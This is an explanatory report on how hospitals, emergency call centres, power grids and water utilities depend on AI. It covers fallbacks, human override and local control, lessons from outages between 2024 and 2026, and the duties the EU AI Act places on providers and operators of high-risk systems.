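# Reliability and local control requirements for AI in critical infrastructure and public safety

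## What does it mean for an essential service to depend on AI?

Essential services are those whose interruption soon endangers life, health or public order: hospitals, emergency call centres, power grids, water utilities and transport. Their operators have long planned for the loss of electricity, telephones and computers, but the loss of artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer risk. AI is software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. In these services it is mostly machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from past data. This includes the large language models that interpret and write text. A service depends on AI to the extent that its work slows down, gets worse or stops when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

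Nobody has a good measure of how much essential services depend on AI. *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure*, a RAND Europe project with the UK's AI Security Institute, starts from the problem that regulators and operators have limited knowledge of where AI is in use, how much organisations rely on it and whether they could recover if it failed.

### Where the AI sits

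According to Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026), the most popular AI tool in medicine is the AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. It neither diagnoses nor recommends treatment. KFF Health News described a 30-minute visit at a practice in Media, Pennsylvania, after which the doctor showed the patient a finished summary of her history, examination findings and treatment plan. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of the US hospitals that use Epic, an electronic record system, have adopted such a tool. Other hospital AI checks new scans for signs of, say, a bleed in the brain and moves suspect cases up the radiologist's list. If the scribe fails, the doctor spends an evening typing notes, but if the scan checker fails, an urgent scan waits its turn in a queue that looks normal.

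Emergency call centres use AI to follow and sort calls. In Sumter County, Florida, which handles about 80,000 calls a year, a Motorola system transcribes and summarises every incoming 911 call. The county's 911 coordinator explained in the Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance* that the system also flags phrases such as "cardiac arrest", so that crews can set off while the operator is still asking questions. New Orleans uses AI more narrowly, for the many calls that come in about a single crash on a busy road. *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026) describes software that steps in only when all operators are busy and a call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already reported.

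Grid control rooms use AI to forecast load, the total demand for electricity. Supply has to match load at every moment and many power stations take time to start, so operators must decide in advance which ones to run. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, manages 90% of the state's load and lists forecasting among its core responsibilities in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Verdict reported that Hydro-Québec, a Canadian utility, began using neural networks, a type of machine learning, to forecast load in October 2023 after five years of research.

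### Advice, action and control

These tools have very different amounts of authority. The scribe, the scan flag and the load forecast advise a person, who still signs the note, reads the scan or schedules the power station. But their advice can largely determine the decision if nobody has the time or confidence to question it. The European Union's AI Act calls this tendency to over-rely on a machine's output "automation bias". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the Act's current wording.

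Other systems act unless someone stops them. *Use of AI for Non Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* describes one such system at a public safety answering point (PSAP), or emergency call centre. The centre spent about 30 days collecting the reasons people rang its non-emergency line, then built a workflow for each. When a new caller speaks, the software compares the words with the phrases that belong to each workflow and, on a match, offers to text the caller a link to the information. If the caller accepts, the call ends. A caller who opts out joins the queue for a human call-taker. Stopping the system is therefore mainly up to the caller, which is a weak safeguard if the caller is confused or frightened. In San Diego County, the sheriff's office told Police1 that its own AI system had diverted almost 20% of non-emergency calls from dispatchers in the first week.

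AI can also control equipment directly. Operational technology (OT) means computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes, such as those in a substation or a water plant. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), published by the US standards institute NIST, also counts building automation and transport systems as OT. Some modern OT controllers run small pre-trained models to balance loads or keep a process in a known safe condition, according to *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance by nine security agencies in seven countries, led by CISA in the US and ASD's ACSC in Australia. The agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone in the control room notices. They also say operators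 should almost certainly not let large language models make safety decisions in OT, since these models can hallucinate, that is, produce a plausible but false answer.

### Four ways to lose the service

Rules and guidance on this subject rely on three remedies. A fallback is another way of doing the work, manual or automatic, when the AI is unavailable or staff do not trust it. Human override is a person's power to reject, reverse or stop what the AI does, with the means and time to do so. Local control is the operator's power to run, change, keep or stop a system without an outside party's permission or services. Which remedy helps depends on how the service lost its AI.

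The simplest case is an AI that staff cannot reach. The vendor's data centre may be down or a digger may have cut the cable, even if the model itself is working. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to function. Staff notice the loss at once, but they need a fallback because there is no output to override. Local control makes the loss rarer. An on-premises system runs on equipment at the operator's own site. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presented a control-room alarm tool whose AI model runs this way. A system capable of disconnected operation keeps running with no link to the internet or the vendor. On-site equipment also breaks, and the operator is then responsible for the repair.

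An AI that is wrong without anyone noticing is harder to deal with. A sensor may feed it bad data, or the model may drift, growing less accurate as conditions move away from the data it learned from. Hydro-Québec had a similar problem with older software. During a heatwave on 22 May 2024, one of its legacy forecasting models expected load to fall as usual, but it did not, and an operator had to intervene, according to Verdict. The intervention worked because somebody had reason to doubt the forecast. To help staff recognize when AI output is doubtful, CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that they learn to check it against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses. They also recommend that operators set thresholds below which the system reverts to non-AI methods. Local control adds little protection, since a faulty model makes the same errors on the operator's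 own server.

Suppliers change and withdraw their products. In September 2025 Bayer confirmed that it would close Calantic and Blackford, two platforms through which hospitals ran radiology AI. *Major shake-up looms for AI platform sector* (Ridley, 2025) reported that Blackford alone carried more than 150 applications from over 60 developers. Bayer promised to honour existing contracts and kept a team in place for the transition, so its customers had some time to rearrange their work. An update can be harder to notice than a withdrawal. When a vendor replaces the model behind an online service, the accuracy that a hospital measured last year no longer applies to the product it is using. Local control addresses both problems, because an operator with its own copy and the right to go on using it can keep the old version running. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters others can download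 and run, make this easier, though an operator that freezes a version also misses the supplier's later fixes. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026), written for American healthcare, treats a product's end of life as a separate phase from incidents and recovery.

Finally, staff may lose the ability to work without the AI because they stop practising while it runs well. CISA and ASD's ACSC list skill erosion among the risks of AI in OT, warning that personnel who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need in an outage. Only rehearsing a fallback helps with this, even if the operator owns the software.

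| How the service loses its AI | Fallback | Human override | Local control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff cannot reach the AI | Keeps the work going | No help | Removes some causes |
| The AI is wrong and nobody notices | Takes over after detection | Stops the error after detection | Little help |
| The supplier changes or withdraws the AI | Bridges the gap | Lets staff reject bad output after a change | Lets the operator keep the old version |
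| Staff can no longer work without the AI | Works only if staff practise it | Stops the AI, and the work with it | No help |

### Why override is no substitute for a fallback

Override and fallback are easy to confuse because both begin with a person deciding not to rely on the AI. *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails*, an opinion piece in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, distinguishes override, a person's ability to stop or overrule the machine, from fallback, the organisation's ability to perform its essential mission afterwards. For example, a call centre might use software to handle a fifth of its non-emergency calls. A supervisor who distrusts the software can switch it off in a second and return those callers to the human queue. But if the centre has cut its staff since introducing the software, the callers will have to wait, so the service gets worse even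 though the override worked.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that systems classed as high-risk be designed so that the people in charge can disregard, override or reverse the output, and can halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. A safe state is a condition in which staff can leave equipment without causing harm. A stationary train is usually in a safe state, but an emergency line that has stopped answering calls is not, whatever the condition of its software. Engineers call a system fail-safe if it stops in a safe state after a fault, and fail-operational if it keeps working. An essential service often has to be fail-operational as a whole, even if the AI inside it simply stops.

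A middle course is graceful degradation, in which a service loses functions in a planned order while the essential ones continue. The Mail & Guardian piece applies this idea to an AI's authority to act. Its imagined AI normally carries out some low-risk decisions by itself, but it loses the power to execute them as data quality falls. With more uncertainty, its recommendations become advisory only. Later, operators receive the underlying information without any AI interpretation, and finally they switch to manual or other prepared procedures. This is one writer's proposal, but it fits the second kind of loss in the table better than a single off switch does, because doubts about a model tend to grow gradually.

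In hospitals and call centres, the fallback is usually a downtime procedure, a written method for working without the computer systems. Any fallback has to survive the event that disabled the AI. A backup forecasting program in the same data centre as the main one fails in the same power cut. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables both a system and its backup.

### What an availability figure measures

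Suppliers commonly express reliability as availability, the share of time a system works when needed. A system with 99.9% availability would be down for 8.76 of the 8,760 hours in a 365-day year.

| Availability | Downtime per year |
|---|---|
| 99% | 87.6 hours (about 3.7 days) |
| 99.9% | 8.76 hours |
| 99.99% | 52.6 minutes |
| 99.999% | 5.3 minutes |

Each additional nine in an availability figure divides the downtime by ten. However, the figure measures only total downtime. At 99.9% availability, the 8.76 hours of downtime a year could be a single outage or about 526 one-minute interruptions, which would affect a hospital very differently. The figure also doesn't show when outages happen, which matters because a storm that cuts a call centre's connection can also increase the number of calls.

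More important for AI, availability doesn't measure correctness. Suppose a county with 80,000 calls a year, spread evenly, buys transcription software with 99.99% availability. The software will be down for eight of those calls on average. If it also garbles one summary in a hundred (an invented rate, for illustration), it will produce about 800 bad summaries, and its availability will still be 99.99%. Security specialists have a separate term, integrity, but the NIST definition that CISA and ASD's ACSC reproduce is about guarding information against improper modification or destruction, so it doesn't cover mistakes by a model that nobody has tampered with.

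### Law, standards and guidance

The documents that call for fallbacks, override or local control vary widely in how binding they are. Binding law assigns enforceable duties to particular parties. The AI Act distinguishes the provider, broadly the body that supplies an AI system under its own name, from the deployer, the body that uses it. A hospital that buys an AI system to read scans is a deployer, while a utility that develops and uses its own forecasting tool can be both. The duties also depend heavily on whether the AI counts as a safety component, a part that serves a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed that term. Under its recitals, AI whose sole purpose is, for example, convenience or better performance does not serve a safety function.

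Even a binding law can include duties that do not apply yet and measures that are optional. The amendment is in force, but the duties on high-risk AI apply only from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded as a safety component in products under EU safety legislation, according to the European Parliament's summary. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, but says only that redundancy "may" include backup or fail-safe plans.

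A technical standard is a detailed specification, usually written by an expert committee, that is voluntary unless a statute, regulator or contract makes it binding. The EU's harmonised standards fall between voluntary and binding. They give providers a ready technical solution for meeting the Act's requirements, and a provider that does not apply them in full must document what other means it will use. The standards are behind schedule, and the European Union cites the delay as one reason compliance has been more burdensome than expected.

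CISA and ASD's ACSC state in their disclaimer that all actions under the document are voluntary. NIST wrote the OT manual by Stouffer and colleagues under a law on the security of federal information systems. Its use is optional for organisations outside government, and many operators of American critical infrastructure are private companies. Guidance can still bind a supplier that signs a purchase contract containing its terms, even if no regulator requires them. For example, the nine agencies suggest that operators ask vendors whether a product can run on-premises or without continuous access to the vendor's cloud, and specify the conditions under which the operator can disable its AI features.

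## What have past outages shown?

Most evidence about what happens when an essential service loses AI comes from outages of other technology. Between July 2024 and July 2026, four large failures hit hospital computers, emergency calls, cloud computing and train radio, and none began with AI. Two more outages, in June and September 2026, took down AI services, but published accounts mostly describe the effects on programmers, customer-support desks and ordinary users.

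### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that monitors large organisations' computers for attacks. On 19 July 2024 the company sent a faulty update over the internet to millions of Windows machines at once, crashing those that installed it. Technicians had to repair each machine in person, which took many organisations hours or days.

No public body tracks such failures in hospitals, so *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured this one from outside, using scans of hospitals' internet addresses that the team was already running to detect ransomware. Every three hours, the scanner probed the addresses of US hospitals that use Epic's records system and counted how many answered. The team treated a hospital as down when its count deviated from its two-week norm by at least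 two standard deviations. A separate scan, every two and a half hours, tested the connections through which Epic exchanges patient data with other software.

By these measures, 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%) had disruptions right after the update. Researchers classed 239 of the 1,098 failed services (21.8%) as patient-facing, including fetal monitoring, records from ambulance crews and access to scans. Another 169 supported operations, such as staff scheduling, and 58 supported research. The largest group, 631 services, was either irrelevant to care or impossible to identify, so the patient-facing share could be higher. About 58% of hospital services recovered within six hours, but 7.8% took more than 48 hours.

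The fallback was usually a downtime procedure. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, staff wrote patient information on paper, according to Healthcare Brew. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals often prepare poorly for downtime and that earlier research associates downtime with more medical errors. Their scans cannot show whether any patient was harmed, or whether staff kept a system running internally while its outside connection was down. The scans are also worse at detecting failures of cloud services, which is a serious gap for understanding AI outages because much AI runs in the cloud.

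### Two failures of Australia's emergency line

On 18 September 2025, engineers from Nokia, a contractor, were upgrading firewalls for the Australian phone company Optus. The first 15 of 18 upgrades had gone well. Before the next one, an engineer isolated the firewall but did not divert its traffic. The network automatically rerouted ordinary calls, but not calls to Triple Zero (000), the emergency number. For almost 14 hours, about 75% of emergency calls from the affected areas failed. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) takes this account from Kerry Schott's independent review, which Optus's board commissioned.

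If a caller's own network cannot carry an emergency call, an Australian mobile phone should switch to any other network in reach, a fallback called camp-on. This worked for only 66 of the 605 phone numbers involved, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. Schott found that the switch could take 40 to 60 seconds, and iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* reported a suspicion that callers hung up first. Optus had also cut how long an emergency call keeps trying to connect from 600 seconds to 10, to help certain Google phones retry faster after a failed call. Other Australian carriers may allow 150 to 600 seconds, and Optus has since returned to 600.

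Optus was slow to notice the regional failure because it monitored emergency calls only as a national total. Alerts went off at both Optus and Nokia, but Nokia's engineers took theirs for a false alarm caused by the upgrade. Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* says that Optus told his department about the problem at 2:45 pm, more than 14 hours after the upgrade began. Seven minutes later, Optus reported that the problem was over and had affected up to 10 calls, though the real number was in the hundreds.

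Accounts differ on the number of deaths. Chisholm linked three to the failure, Information Age reported an initial count of four that Optus later revised, and Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) gives two. The communications regulator, ACMA (2026), has taken Optus to court, alleging 1,005 breaches of each of two duties to connect emergency calls.

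Schott counted ten mistakes and blamed a lack of care and discipline. Surfing Complexity, an engineering blog, objects that the engineer had correctly followed a procedure reviewed by three colleagues and had isolated the firewall out of caution. RNZ (2025) adds that Optus had given Nokia incorrect instructions. The blog's objection is persuasive on this point, because stricter adherence to a procedure that omits the fallback would not have connected more calls.

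Telstra, another Australian phone company, had a different failure on 8 July 2026, after staff restarted a server that synchronises the mobile network's clocks. The New Daily (2026) reported that the server's clock reset to 2006, which invalidated the digital certificates that parts of the network use to recognise each other. The supplier had first warned of the problem in November 2020. *Triple Zero Senate Inquiry, opening statement from Vicki Brady*, the company's account to parliament, reports that the fault disrupted about 45% of calls and data sessions at its peak. Most services were working again by 10 am, but a related fault in emergency calls lasted until 10:38 the next morning.

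This time camp-on worked. Rival networks carried about 3,200 more emergency calls from Telstra customers than usual. 59,321 emergency calls connected and 611, about 1%, failed. Telstra completed a welfare check for each of the 611, and Brady knew of no life-threatening outcome. V/Line had to stop its regional trains in Victoria because the outage disabled the train radio and interfered with its backup, according to the Premier of Victoria's *Victoria Expects More Than Compensation From Telstra* (2026).

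### The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing from clusters of data centres called regions. On 19 and 20 October 2025, services in its northern Virginia region were disrupted for about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the start of the disruption to DNS, the internet system that turns a service's name into the numerical addresses of its machines.

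AWS uses several copies of a program to keep these directory entries current, so that one can fail without stopping the work. That night one copy ran unusually slowly and overwrote a new entry for DynamoDB, a widely used database, with an old one. A second copy, which was removing outdated entries, then deleted the old one. This left DynamoDB without an address. The automation could not repair the damage, so engineers had to correct it by hand, and customers could reach the database again after just under three hours.

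The rest of the delay came from recovery. Servers that were already running stayed healthy, but AWS could not reliably start new ones until the following afternoon. The program that manages the physical machines had a backlog so large that its tasks expired before it could finish them, and AWS had no established procedure for that situation. At call centres using Amazon Connect, an AWS service, callers heard busy tones or silence, and some staff could not sign in. AWS does not name the customers affected, so it is unclear from its account whether they included any health or emergency lines.

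Customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use them, although the copies fell out of sync with the Virginia region. Other fallbacks made matters worse. AWS's support site switched to another region as planned, but a faulty account-checking system then locked out legitimate users. Automatic health checks also tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, so working equipment failed the checks. The failover system then removed capacity that customers needed, until engineers switched it off.

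### When the AI service itself fails

Anthropic's AI model Claude had an outage on 2 June 2026. The company began investigating at 06:04 UTC, had a fix in place by 10:42 and declared the incident over at 11:49, five hours and 45 minutes after the first notice. Anthropic's incident notice, *Elevated errors across multiple models* (2026), lists the affected services as the chat site, the developer console, the programming tool Claude Code and the API, through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. It does not give a cause.

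Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, reported that such a failure stops coding assistants, customer-support bots that sort enquiries, and data processing that relies on a language model. Engineers could fall back on writing code by hand, but a business that had connected its product to Claude's API and had no other way of doing the work received only error messages.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok all had problems at once, a more worrying case for anyone planning a backup. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called outages common but a simultaneous failure of all three unusual. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* compared the companies' published timelines and put the overlap at 93 minutes. That figure probably overstates how long customers had no working alternative. OpenAI told WIRED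 that its fault began around 7:43 am Pacific time and that it had a solution in place by about 8:17, 34 minutes later. Anthropic's partial outage ran from 6:23 to 9:16 and affected some models more than others.

When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic cited infrastructure problems, and Grok's owner pointed to an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Grok's owner also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", which implies that other companies used the centre. This is a reason to ask whether the three services shared equipment, but it does not show that they did. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the providers have identified no common cause, so the overlap may have been a coincidence.

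Cursor, a programming tool, also failed that morning, even though it uses models from several companies. It blamed the problems at Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

An AI company can also lose part of its service when its own suppliers fail. IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025) records that Claude's chat site was down for about three hours on 18 November 2025 because of an outside vendor. A year later, a Microsoft fault stopped many of Claude's requests to customers' email and calendars for just over 24 hours. A hospital assessing an AI company's reliability would therefore also need to ask who its suppliers are.

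### Measured uptime and contractual promises

Anthropic (2026) publishes the uptime of each of its services over the previous 90 days. The table shows the figures from two dates, with percentages converted to hours.

| Service | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 90 days to 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chat site | 98.82% (25.5 hours down) | 99.36% (13.8 hours down) |
| Claude API | 99.17% (17.9 hours down) | 99.46% (11.7 hours down) |
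| Claude for Government | 99.92% (1.7 hours down) | 100.0% (none recorded) |

The two periods overlap by about two weeks, and both include the outage of 2 June. Claude for Government shows no downtime in the later period, so it apparently stayed up that day. The same company can evidently offer quite different reliability to different customers, so a utility that buys access through the ordinary API cannot assume it will get the reliability that government customers get.

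Reported uptime also depends on how the provider counts partial failures. *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026), from the independent tracking service Pingoru, shows at least one open incident during 365 of the 720 hours in June. Anthropic's figure for the chat site implies fewer than 14 hours of downtime in a 90-day period that includes all of June. Both can be accurate, because an incident may affect a single model or feature and may stay open long after service has recovered for most users. An operator needs to know which failures are counted before relying on either number. The tracker's incident count fell from 44 in July to nine in September, so the service may now be more reliable than the spring figures suggest.

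These figures measure past uptime, and a contract may promise more or less. Anthropic's status page does not list the uptime the company owes its customers, so the figures alone cannot show a breach of contract. For comparison, a contract promising 99.9% uptime over 90 days would allow about 2.2 hours of downtime. The API had about eight times as much in the period to 10 June and more than five times as much in the period to 26 August. Even if a provider breaks a firm uptime promise, the customer is usually entitled to a credit on its bill, which does not help it answer emergency calls during an outage.

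Status pages can fail too. Anthropic reported that on 14 August users had difficulty reaching its status page because of an invalid certificate. Control rooms and hospitals need their own way to detect that an AI service has stopped.

### What the outages have in common

| Outage | Trigger | What the fallback did | AI service failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Vendor's software update | Paper procedures kept some work going | No |
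| Optus, September 2025 | Contractor's firewall upgrade | Few phones switched network | No |
| AWS, October 2025 | Fault in the provider's automation | Copies in other regions worked, but some failovers backfired | No |
| Telstra, July 2026 | Restart of a time server | Phones switched network, but train radio lost its backup | No |
| Claude, 2 June 2026 | Not published | Depended on each customer's arrangements | Yes |
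| ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 3 September 2026 | Routing error, unspecified infrastructure fault and computing-centre outage | Switching to another of the three could fail | Yes |

Four of the six cases are therefore evidence about AI only by analogy. The analogy is close where an AI product relies on the same cloud, network or security software, but weaker for failures specific to AI, such as a model that keeps running while giving worse answers.

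In the four cases without AI, the essential services had little or no control over the event that interrupted them. CrowdStrike is the clearest example of a change pushed from outside. Its software ran on the hospitals' own computers, yet a single remote update could disable them. AI run on-premises would have the same weakness if the vendor could still change it at will. Local control therefore has to include control over updates, especially the ability to test each one on a few machines first. The Amazon case fits less well because the outage came from an old defect, not a new update. The defect surfaced when two automated processes happened to interfere with each other.

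In most of these cases, many services also depended on one supplier. Hospitals with separate computer systems had outages on the same morning because they used the same security product. Buying AI from separate companies may not prevent this if those companies depend on the same cloud region or computing centre.

Backups were often less independent than they looked. V/Line had a second radio system, but the Telstra fault affected both. During the Amazon outage, Redshift database customers in every region temporarily lost one way of authorising queries because a defect made the software depend on a service in Virginia. Camp-on worked in the Telstra outage partly because it used other companies' networks. But it failed for most Optus callers, which shows that a backup must not only be independent but also take over before the person who needs it gives up.

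The Optus case also shows that an outage can be hard to notice. Most calls were getting through, so the national figures looked normal. An AI tool that handles only a small share of a hospital's scans or a call centre's conversations could also fail unnoticed, particularly if staff expect it to be silent most of the time.

### Has an AI outage harmed patients or infrastructure?

No published account of the June and September AI outages reports that the loss of AI harmed a patient or caused a power, water, transport or emergency system to fail. The most serious documented consequences among the six cases were the deaths linked to the Optus failure, which was a telephone network outage, not an AI outage.

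A lack of recorded harm is weak evidence that AI outages are harmless. Tully and colleagues knew of no American health body that could monitor hospital system failures in near real time. If a radiologist read a scan late because the sorting software was down, the delay might never be reported to anyone counting AI outages.

Cyberattacks on hospitals suggest that an outage can stop care even when the failed software does not treat patients. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* describes an attack on Dax General Hospital in France that disabled the digital tracking of sterilised equipment. Staff could no longer verify that instruments were safe, so the hospital cancelled operations. The disruption from these attacks can also last far longer than the AI outages of 2026. When a successful attack forces hospitals onto downtime procedures, the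 downtime lasts more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. The Claude outage of 2 June lasted less than six hours.

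## What does European Union law require?

Three European Union (EU) laws apply to essential services that depend on AI. The AI Act regulates the AI system. It requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can overrule and stop the systems, but it leaves backups optional. The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity and the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive regulate the operators of these services, which must plan for disruption whether or not they use AI. None of these laws requires operators to run AI on-premises.

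The AI Act became law in 2024. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended it with effect from 27 July 2026, changing which systems count as high-risk and when most duties begin.

### When is infrastructure AI high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that can make a stand-alone AI system high-risk, and critical infrastructure is one of them. AI that sorts emergency calls has its own entry, and AI in medical devices comes under the Act's rules for products. For infrastructure, the test has five steps:

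1. Check the sector. Annex III covers the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.
2. Check whether the system is a safety component. It is one if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers them.
3. Check the exclusion. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component.
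4. Check the exception to that exclusion. If the system's failure would endanger health and safety, it is a safety component after all.
5. Check the exemption for minor tasks. A provider can treat a listed system as not high-risk if, for example, it does only a narrow procedural job and poses no significant risk. The provider has to document this assessment and register the system.

The amendment rewrote the definition in step 2 and added steps 3 and 4. The European Union explains in a recital that the old definition risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. The provider now determines the intended purpose, but it cannot avoid high-risk classification by describing a dangerous system as an efficiency tool, because step 4 depends on what happens when the system fails. The definition covers danger to property, but the exception in step 4 covers only health and safety, so an optimiser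 that could wreck a transformer without hurting anyone might stay excluded.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would narrow the test further by treating infrastructure AI as high-risk only if a member state has formally identified the operator as critical under the CER Directive. A small town's water company could therefore use the same software as a large city's without the same legal protection. Vendors may not know which customers have this status, because operators need not disclose it. To address this, the Commission says operators can require AI Act compliance in their purchase contracts without giving the reason.

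The draft also sorts examples:

| Sector | Safety component | Not a safety component |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Pressure sensor; prediction of sewage overflow that affects drinking water | No example given |
| Electricity | Cameras and radar that protect a site's perimeter; anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Demand forecasts; warnings of coming outages; forecasts of grid imbalances |
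| Road traffic | Traffic-light control; detection of heavy objects on weak bridges | Traffic-flow analysis; prediction of maintenance needs |
| Gas | No example given | Prediction of pipeline maintenance needs |
| Digital infrastructure | Fire-alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Prediction of network load |

By this list, the load forecasts that ERCOT and Hydro-Québec use would not be high-risk in Europe. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast of grid imbalances could affect stability and interrupt the electricity supply, but excludes such forecasts because the link to harm is indirect. It is stricter about products. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that a combustion optimiser in a household gas appliance would count as a safety component, since its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion.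 The draft test therefore mainly concerns direct physical harm. AI whose failure interrupts a service without damaging anything can fall outside the Act's main duties, even if people depend on the service.

Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. It puts anomaly detection for electricity grids on the high-risk list when it supports critical decisions, but not when it merely "enriches" an operator's choices. It also states that human involvement has no effect on whether a use is on the list, yet it excludes outage warnings partly because a person decides what to do about them.

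The infrastructure entry of Annex III does not cover railways or aviation. Their AI can come under product laws in Section B of Annex I, but Articles 9 to 15 do not apply directly to those products. EU rule-makers only have to take the Act's requirements into account when they write rules for the sector. The Digital Omnibus also moved machinery into Section B, and the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

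### A pressure controller and a maintenance scheduler

Suppose a water company uses an AI controller to adjust pumps and valves so that pressure stays within safe limits, and the government has identified the company as critical. The sector is on the list and the controller's purpose is to prevent harm, so it is a safety component. The Commission's draft counts an AI pressure sensor as one, and a controller has more direct influence over the water. Step 4 would cover the same product even if the vendor sold it purely as a way to save electricity, which might seem to exclude it under step 3. Its failure could still endanger health, because too much pressure can burst a main and too little can let contaminated water into the pipes.

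Under the draft guidelines, the assessment of whether an AI system is a safety component should consider whether a redundant or backup system could prevent the harm. If mechanical relief valves and a separate low-pressure cut-off would protect the network whatever the AI did, the company could argue that the controller is not a safety component. This gives operators a reason to keep protection that does not depend on AI. However, the classification could stop being valid if someone later removed the valves to save money.

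The company might also use AI to predict which pumps are wearing out and to schedule repairs. The draft guidelines give grounds both to include and to exclude such a system. Their general criteria include AI that detects a need for maintenance, if neglecting the work could lead directly to physical harm. But their examples exclude AI that predicts maintenance needs for roads, where it is one of several precautions, and for gas pipelines, where the safety systems work independently of the AI.

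The scheduler's classification probably depends on whether engineers would find the worn pump without it. If they still inspect every pump on a fixed timetable and the AI only sets the order of jobs, the scheduler is an efficiency tool. If the company has dropped those inspections and relies on the AI to find dangerous wear, a missed warning could hurt people, so the scheduler is likely to be high-risk.

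### What must the provider build in?

Articles 9, 14 and 15 apply to the provider. For critical infrastructure, the provider checks its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the system before sale.

Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life. The provider must identify and evaluate known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must first eliminate or reduce each risk through design, as far as technically feasible, then control the risks it cannot eliminate and give deployers the information they need. It must also test the system before sale against metrics set in advance. For example, the provider of a pressure controller would have to plan for false sensor readings, which are a foreseeable risk.

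Article 14 requires the provider to enable people to use override powers, but only "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build the necessary measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. The Act requires the system to halt in a safe state when someone stops it, because a stop button that cuts power to every pump could be more dangerous than the fault.

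Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the accuracy levels in the instructions, so the operator can check the system's performance against them. Backup and fail-safe plans are optional, so a provider could meet the article's resilience requirement with other measures, such as checks that reject impossible sensor readings. Article 15 sets no minimum uptime and does not require a water supply to continue when the AI stops.

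Providers often build on another company's model. The two companies must then agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act, but the agreement does not have to cover uptime.

### What must the operator do?

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

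The duty to suspend use has the largest practical effect. If the operator has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. The Act does not specify how the operator should do the work during the suspension. A water company without a fallback would have to choose between breaking the law and running the network without pressure control. This is a strong reason to have a fallback, although Article 26 does not explicitly require one.

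| Article | Who | Must | May, or left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Manage risks throughout the system's life and test before sale | Choice of measures |
| 14 | Provider | Enable people to overrule and stop the system, as appropriate and proportionate | Whether the provider or the deployer puts each measure in place |
| 15 | Provider | Make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults | Backup or fail-safe plans |
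| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent staff, monitor the system and suspend risky use | How to do the work during a suspension |

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that an operator can also become a provider by accident if it uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. If engineers connected a commercial language model to the pressure alarms, the water company could have to meet Articles 9, 14 and 15 itself. The original supplier must normally share technical documentation and known failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that customers are not to turn its product into a high-risk system.

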